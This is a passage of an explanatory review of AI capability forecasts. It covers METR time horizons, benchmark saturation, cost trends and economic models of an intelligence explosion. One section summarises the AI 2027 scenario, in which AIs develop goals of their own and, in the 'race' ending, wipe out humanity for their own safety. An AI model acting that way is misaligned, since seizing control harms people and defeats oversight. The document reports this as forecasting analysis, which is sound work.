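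METR replaced its task suite in November with one that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by this measure, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because timing several experts on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive.

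METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. In a public contest to train a small language model faster, people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so even the best was cheaper than people only for small improvements.

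### Extending the line

If the length of software tasks that AI can complete four times out of five doubles every four months, it will reach a month of human work in April 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach that length in September 2029. A work month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, or about 5.75 doublings. Counting from May 2026, these take 23 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one.

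Starting from a 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate would leave only 3.4 doublings and make the dates earlier by about nine months on the fast trend and sixteen months on the slow one. The choice of success rate matters nearly as much as the choice of trend, but every combination still gives a date before 2030.

The two lines separate quickly after that. Counting a work year as 2,000 hours, the 80% horizon would become:

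| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Fast line ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2030 | 2 work months | 6 work years | 35-fold |
| May 2035 | 68 work years | 208,000 work years | 3,000-fold |
| May 2045 | 10 million work years | 220 trillion work years | 23 million-fold |

A forty-year career is about 80,000 hours. The fast line passes this in the spring of 2031 and the slow one in late 2034. No single person could finish a longer task, so METR could not measure how long a person takes to do it. A large team might finish one, but METR counts work as one task only if people cannot easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Nobody could set a task as long as the figures for 2045, so a trend in time horizons can neither support nor refute Kurzweil's date.

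The growth rate could also change before then. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that requiring a fixed success rate understates AI's ability on long tasks, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. An agent that succeeds on 40% of month-long projects may already be as good as the people it would replace. When AI is measured against human reliability, the post finds some support for faster-than-exponential growth that would make the time horizon infinite at a finite date. METR found that an exponential fitted its own measure much better than such a curve for models released up to March 2025. It has also seen no sign of the trend levelling off.

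### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's suite covers a narrow range of work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Each model gets a capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a steepness, which is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. Epoch fits these values to all the known results at once. This puts models tested only on hard benchmarks on the same scale as models tested only on easy ones.

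Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch later found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gain of five points in about two months was faster than the trend. But records come in jumps, so one large jump is weak evidence that the trend has sped up.

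Progress looks linear on the ECI and exponential on METR's measure. Both can describe the same models, because the shape of the trend depends on the unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good unit. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that going from 150 to 160 on a capability index is the same improvement as going from 160 to 170. Benchmarks can usually rank two models correctly, but they don't show how much better one is. If Lewis is right, the ECI can show that Fable 5.2 is ahead of its predecessors, but a forecast of 300 points in 2035 would have no definite meaning.

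Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries problems and developers reward correct solutions. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, when models worked without external tools, but it had too little early data to rule one out. The faster progress may not extend to work that computers can't check.

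Models also quickly reach near-perfect scores on new benchmarks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. A better model cannot score noticeably higher on these. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, had the same problem. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the paper's 37 benchmarks, so the paper had to add imaginary harder tests to get a rough estimate.

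### Falling costs and paid freelance work

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). At that rate, work an AI agent does for $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The cost of some scores has fallen much faster. In less than eighteen months, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

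These figures track the falling price of a fixed level of ability. Companies don't necessarily spend less on the strongest models, because users can pay for longer reasoning and more agents. A low price is also less useful when the model misunderstands the job. Zvi Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's 6.2 models reach a given benchmark score at a much lower price than Anthropic's, but most of the user feedback he collected on Astra was negative.

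The Remote Labor Index tests work that is closer to what customers would pay for. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 freelance projects, including architecture, game development and video work, that clients had paid professionals to do. Evaluators compare an AI agent's result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

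This is a sixteen-fold gain in thirteen months, but another is impossible on a scale that ends at 100%. Progress on such tests often follows an S-curve, with the fastest gains in the middle and slow gains at the end on the hardest projects. The index is also a useful check on METR's time horizons. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a work week on METR's tasks, but it met the standard on only a fifth of these projects, even though half of all the projects had taken the professionals less than twelve hours.

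### What drives the trends

Developers improve models partly by training them with more computing power and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute, the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, grew about elevenfold a year.

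Sevilla and colleagues asked whether power, chips, data or delays inside very large computer clusters would stop the fourfold growth. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, was probably feasible by 2030, and that power and chip production would be the tightest limits. A single data centre campus with 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of one to five large nuclear reactors, might not be enough, but developers could spread a run over several sites if the connections between them were fast enough.

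Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, expected developers to use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can partly replace this text with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own training material by practising on problems with checkable answers. This works best in the fields where measured capability is already rising fastest. Reinforcement learning may also have given a one-off boost. It began with a small share of computing power, so companies could expand it much faster than their total supply, but once its share is large, it can grow only as fast as that supply.

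Cost is the firmest long-run limit on these trends. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year, and projected that it would exceed $1 billion by 2027. If costs kept growing at that rate from $1 billion in 2027, a single run would cost about $14 billion in 2030, $1.1 trillion in 2035 and $88 trillion in 2040, which is most of what the world economy now produces in a year. Growth in training spending must therefore slow well before 2040, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

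### If growth slows around 2030

Suppose a milestone needs a thousand times the computing power of the largest run in 2030. If computing power grows fourfold a year, developers reach the milestone in 2035. If companies instead hold their budgets constant after 2030, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. At the sixteen-month doubling time in Kurzweil's figures, a thousand-fold gain takes until 2043. The slowdown doesn't affect a milestone reached in 2029. This is why a forecaster can, without contradiction, give AGI a high chance before about 2030 and a much lower chance in each later year.

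Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this reasoning to METR's measure. They argued that algorithms improve partly because researchers have more computing power for experiments, so slower growth in computing power would slow algorithmic progress too. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, they found that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggested. The model excludes the main way this delay could be avoided, which is AI research that speeds itself up without more chips. It also predates the gains of 2026, which came faster than growth in computing power alone would explain.

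### Clean tasks and messy work

METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Witkin objects that, as METR itself acknowledges, agents in these tasks don't have to deal with other people or agents, rarely have to ration a scarce resource and are seldom punished for a single mistake, unlike in ordinary work. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased group of METR's peers. This second objection matters less for the trend, because a uniform error in those times wouldn't change the doubling time. If the group were uniformly twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, which is an error of one doubling, or four to seven months.

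Messier tasks could follow a different trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared other kinds of task, including self-driving and ordinary computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It has also found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does.

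The November suite included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They made some progress on designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are still too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time for judgement.

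OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's formula to these rates, using the midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. It doubled every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, so agents became much more likely to succeed on long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

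In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) attacks the forecasts mainly over this gap. At 80% success, estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Faisal puts those internal horizons at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. A horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would have to double 9.3 times to reach a work month. It would get there in November 2029 if it doubled every four months and in March 2032 if it doubled every seven, about one and a half to two and a half years later than the dates from METR's tasks. Naam expects a longer delay because the gap has been growing.

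Critics replied to Naam that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison, and that some real tasks are impossible. The last objection is serious for any 80% figure. If one task in five is impossible as described, because a file is missing or the experiment could never have worked, even a perfect agent succeeds at most 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon less, and OpenAI's work shows steady improvement on that measure. The 50% horizon is still more than ten times shorter than a work week, so the gap between tests and practice is real, though probably smaller than 33-fold.

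Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Staff graded six recent models by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and no model met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did as well as a contractor. A single organisation's tasks are a small sample, and 82% of an employee's standard may already be worth paying for. But longer time horizons would not obviously fix the faults that staff found in research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

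## The theory of an intelligence explosion

So far, AI capability has risen while companies kept adding chips, researchers and money. In an intelligence explosion, AI doing its own research would speed up progress even if companies stopped adding these. I. J. Good thought this would "unquestionably" happen once a machine could outthink people. Philosophers have since identified an unstated premise in his argument, and economists are trying to test whether it is true.

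### Good's argument and its missing premise

Written as premises and a conclusion, Good's argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors can design better machines again, and the gains neither shrink too fast nor take too long.
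5. Machine intelligence therefore soon leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good gave no argument about how large the gains would be or how long each would take, and the conclusion depends on both.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reformulated the argument using three levels of machine intelligence: AI (about human level), AI+ (above human level) and AI++ (far above human level). His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a catastrophe or a ban prevents it. A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument complained in an article for the technology think tank IEET that Chalmers refused to define any of the three levels.

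The step from AI+ to AI++ is the hardest to defend. Prinz (2012), in a commentary on the paper, describes Chalmers's case for it as a simple induction: if machines reach intelligence of degree n, they will eventually reach degree n+1, and this seems true for any n. But a series can keep rising and still stay below a fixed limit. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on the one before, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

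Chalmers therefore needs a stronger premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as good as the first machine. Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper concentrated on it. The thesis does not specify how long each generation takes to build. If the first took a year and each later one took twice as long as the last, the tenth would take 512 years.

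David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes this premise, arguing that the growth it requires is scientifically implausible and that neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom has given good enough reasons to expect it. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the same central issue, which he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

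### A growth model with three outcomes

Economists have a standard way to state the missing premise, adapted from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a developer gets from a given set of chips. Let R be research effort, and g the yearly growth rate of A. Then

g = c Rᵃ A⁻ᵇ

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures the returns to research effort. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast, and if a is 0.5, they make it improve only 41% faster, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same researchers make progress 29% more slowly each time software doubles in efficiency.

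While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. Now suppose AI does all of it, on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives a growth rate proportional to Aᵃ × A⁻ᵇ, which is Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. There are three possible outcomes:

- If a is greater than b, every improvement raises the growth rate, and software improves faster than exponentially.
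- If a equals b, the growth rate stays constant, and software improves exponentially.
- If a is less than b, every improvement lowers the growth rate, and progress slows down although AI is doing all the research.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2ᵃ⁻ᵇ, so each doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. Starting from a first doubling of six months:

| a − b | Eleventh doubling takes | Thousand-fold gain (10 doublings) takes | Million-fold gain (20 doublings) takes |
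|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 months | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 24 months | 10 years | 50 years |

With a − b at 0.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. The times form a geometric series, so their total never exceeds about 3.9 years, however many doublings there are. With a − b at −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the eleventh takes four times as long as the first. Nobody can measure a − b precisely, and a change of 0.4 in it lengthens the forecast from less than four years to half a century.

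### Why an explosion would stop

Taken literally, the model predicts that software becomes infinitely good after 3.9 years if a − b is 0.2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical infinity and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for what could happen in the world. Software cannot improve without limit, because a useful computation always takes some operations and a chip can perform only so many per second. Some parts of AI software are already close to their limit. For instance, a program that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

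Near such limits, the difficulty of finding new ideas increases much faster, so b rises above a and growth slows. If the limit were a million times today's efficiency, software would reach it after 3.6 years, and the infinitely many doublings that the algebra implies over the next three months would never happen. Experiments and training runs also take time, and software cannot double in efficiency every hour if testing a new method takes a week. A real explosion would therefore look like a very steep S-curve.

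In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) say that three things determine the size of an explosion: the distance to these limits, the returns to further research, and the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research from people.

That initial speed-up can matter a great deal even if a is less than b. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz think full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. If research effort rises a thousandfold, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, progress speeds up about eightfold (1,000 to the power 0.3). If software efficiency had been doubling every eight months,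 the next doubling takes one month. The acceleration is not self-sustaining, because each later doubling takes 15% longer, and after fifteen of them the pace is back to eight months. By then software is 33,000 times as efficient as at the start, and getting there has taken 3.9 years instead of the ten it would have taken at the old pace.

### What researchers know about the returns

An intelligence explosion requires a/b to be above 1. Forecasters can estimate this ratio from history without knowing a or b. If research effort has grown while software has improved at a steady rate, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so a/b equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

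Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year and that research effort, a spending-weighted average of staff and computing, also triples. The ratio of the two growth rates is then exactly 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown. Both figures are uncertain. They list one estimate that overall efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the ratio to 2.1, and another that efficiency in the main training stage of the largest models grows 2.5-fold, which would lower it to 0.8. Research effort may also be growing faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless growth in software efficiency has sped up to match, the returns to research effort are lower than the older data suggest.

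In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the returns. They argue from the empirical estimates that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and accelerate progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* extends the argument with a more detailed model. Both papers rely heavily on the same earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement about the returns should count largely as one piece of evidence.

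The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical in November 2026. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they found AI progress had accelerated, but each unit of progress cost more research money than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Economists have found the same in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress takes ever more researchers. In the growth model, this means b is greater than zero, which doesn't rule out an explosion because a could still be greater than b.

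Cunningham and colleagues also tried a more direct test. The simple model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. They replaced this assumption with two steps that researchers can in principle measure. Better software raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a higher score makes the model more useful for research. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. With returns of 1, the loop sustains itself only if that gain at least doubles research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

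The evidence available to Cunningham and colleagues pointed to a weaker loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. That would make the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

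Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a larger shortfall than Cunningham's. Uncertainty about how much AI helps could explain most of the difference. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a 1.4-fold to 2-fold benefit. If the true benefit over those 16 points was in that range, Cunningham's calculation implies that the loop must become about four to seven times stronger.

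An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If AI contributed almost nothing during the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight, each of those last eight brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution of each point is probably growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

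### Research needs experiments as well as thinkers

AI researchers have to test their ideas as well as think of them, and large tests need many chips. The simple model leaves out this testing. If a company's AI produces a thousand promising ideas a day but the company has enough chips to test only ten, the other 990 have to wait.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on how easily thinking can replace computing. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough good thinkers can make up for missing chips, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, however many thinkers there are. With the number of chips fixed, their conditions for an explosion are:

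| Thinking and computing are | σ | Software explodes if |
|---|---|---|
| easy to substitute | above 1 | a is greater than b |
| moderately easy to substitute | exactly 1 | a × (thinking's weight in research) is greater than b |
| hard to substitute | below 1 | b is less than zero, so ideas get easier to find |

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, there is a software explosion if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the outcome also depends on the weight of thinking in research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a weight of 0.7 for research in general, because labor accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 gives 0.56, which is less than 0.6, so progress slows down. The weight is probably even lower at AI companies, which spend a great deal on chips. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu think an explosion is implausible, because ideas would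 have to become easier to find as software improved. In that case, even a fixed staff of human researchers would cause an explosion.

One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing and researchers can substitute for each other, uses data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and the more the companies responded by using more computing per employee, the higher σ must be. The estimate was 2.58, well above the level at which chips stop being a bottleneck.

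Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of calculations. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, its price rises as models grow, even while each calculation gets cheaper. Using this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinkers would add nothing without extra experiments.

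The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly record of how much computing each company used for research, so they applied a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, one part research to three parts training, to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and the estimate of −0.10 depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the error were the same every year, but outsiders do not know whether it was.

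In reply to the bottleneck argument, Eth and Davidson point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. A company with fixed chips could therefore run more and more experiments as its software improved, provided researchers can learn what they need from experiments at a fixed level of capability. If the experiments have to keep up with the best model, the company can still run only the same number of them, because better algorithms improve that model and the experiments alike.

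Much therefore depends on whether small experiments predict results in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. AI that is better than people at drawing conclusions from small tests would further reduce the computing power that research needs. Past progress gives some reason to doubt that small tests are reliable, since many algorithmic gains have been larger in big models than in small ones. Some improvements might be of little use until a company has more chips. But researchers may have found such improvements because their companies were building ever larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't depend on its growth.

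Companies could settle much of this by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, then comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### The work that remains for people

An explosion can also stall if AI cannot do some part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve. It can become more efficient, so that the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable, so that a smaller share of tasks requires people. Running more copies does not help with a task that none of them can do, so if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of research.

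Smith quotes Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI already works at about ten times human speed and that, without nights or weekends off, an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. Suppose such researchers take over tasks that used to fill 90% of a project's time, and people still do the rest at their old speed. The project then takes 10% + 90%/50, or 11.8%, of its former time, so it goes only 8.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times as fast. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats three things as decisive in any field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

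Large numbers of copies may also contribute less than the models assume. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel. Adding agents helps a group solve many problems faster but does much less to help it solve harder ones, and the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. In the growth model, this means a small value of a. Naam acknowledges that there are few experiments and that better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

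Counting copies can also underestimate an explosion, because better software may produce smarter researchers rather than more of them. A thousand competent students may never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician finds in a week. We can therefore learn little about the returns to smarter researchers from the past returns to hiring more human ones. This uncertainty affects Eth and Davidson's estimates as much as those of their critics.

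Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where in three years AI went from adding unreliably to solving famous open problems. In both fields, progress often comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, and researchers can check the results. These similarities are a good reason to expect AI to become excellent at much of AI research. But testing whether a new training method works in a large model may take a large training run, while a computer can check a proof without training anything. An AI that is superb at both could therefore still advance mathematics much faster than it advances AI.

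### Software, chip design and chip factories

The calculations so far hold the number of chips fixed. Forethought's slower loops, through chip design and chip production, would add computing power.

| Loop | What AI improves | What sets the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms and training data | experiments and training runs, from hours to months |
| Chip design | the computing power of each chip | design, testing and manufacture, from months to years |
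| Chip production | the number of chips | building factories, their machines and power supplies, usually years |

The software loop could therefore go through many rounds before the production loop finished its first. But the software loop would soon approach the limits of existing chips, while the production loop would keep raising those limits by adding factories.

When a is less than b, ordinary growth in chips changes the result, even with no help from AI. The supply of AI computing has been doubling about every seven months. Suppose AI does all the research, a is 0.3 and b is 0.5. With a fixed number of chips, software progress keeps slowing down. If the number of chips doubles every seven months, the extra chips run more AI researchers, and software settles into doubling about every 4.7 months (7 × 0.2/0.3). Progress is then fast but not explosive, and this pace lasts only as long as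 companies can pay for the chips.

The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) presents a growth model in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In this model, the two effects can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so growth can become explosive even if no single loop is strong enough on its own.

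Cunningham and colleagues use a version of this model in which the loops' strengths are added together and the total has to exceed 1. If the software loop supplies about 0.56, as the figure of 9% per point implies, the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44. Nobody has yet measured whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop because they run through revenue, investment and construction. If acceleration depended on them, the takeoff would probably last years, which would give people more warning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid technological progress would eventually cause an "industrial explosion", in which industry expands at an ever faster rate.

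### An explosion in some abilities only

The growth model represents the level of software as a single number, so it cannot represent AI that improves very unevenly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient makes training as a whole only about twice as efficient, because the other process still uses as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It would look like the start of an explosion until the unimproved process accounted for nearly all of the computing power used.

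They also describe a loop that sustains itself in some fields and not in others. An AI can be good at AI research without being good at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Since computers can check the results of much AI research, AI companies' algorithms could improve ever faster while most of the economy changed little.

Whether an intelligence explosion is likely depends on how far ability in one subject carries over to others. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson suspects that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, rather than a few general tricks that make everything easier to learn. On this view, developers would have to work on many subjects separately, and superhuman ability in mathematics and programming would not carry over to the rest. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) also challenges the common inference that general superintelligence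 would arrive shortly after AI research is automated.

Training data are one reason for the unevenness. AI can produce its own practice material in mathematics, but not so easily for work whose quality becomes clear only after months in the real world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need new methods to learn more from fewer examples, as people do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow progress could quickly become broad if an AI that was good only at research discovered such a method while trying to raise its benchmark scores.

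## Simulation models and written scenarios of the path to superintelligence

A growth model shows which conditions would produce an intelligence explosion, but not when one would happen. To estimate a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how capable AI is now, how fast companies are adding chips and researchers, and how much each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next. Some forecasters use these estimates to write a scenario, a detailed story of one way events might go. Others run a simulation many times with different values, which gives a range of dates. The AI Futures Project has done both, and has revised its dates four times since April 2025. It explained each revision, so readers can see which changes came from new evidence and which from corrections to the method.

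### AI 2027 and its most likely year

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own models to do AI research. At first the models make algorithmic progress only 50% faster. During 2027 AI takes over the coding and then the research, and superintelligence arrives before the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI wipes out humanity around 2030 for its own safety. In the "slowdown" ending, a few people keep control of AI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects power in that case to pass by default to a small group of technology executives and US officials.

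The five wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each point what would most plausibly happen next, then scrapped the result and started again. A story built this way can be plausible at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole. For example, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would develop the goals they have in the story, where they value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose.

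The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' most likely single year, which is usually earlier than the median. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% in later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50% until 2029. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, the other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

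Reporters often missed the difference between a most likely year and a median. When the group published later dates at the end of 2025, The Independent reported a delay of about three years, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the group as backpedaling from a prediction that AI would probably code autonomously by 2027. Both compared an old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to around 2030. The reporters were right that the dates had moved later, though, and the dates from the group's model had moved further than its forecasters' own estimates.

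### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, simulates a leading AI company. Its core is a loop:

1. People and AI agents together supply the company's coding.
2. Coding and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste determines how much it learns from each experiment.
4. What it learns makes its software more efficient, although each gain is harder to find than the last.
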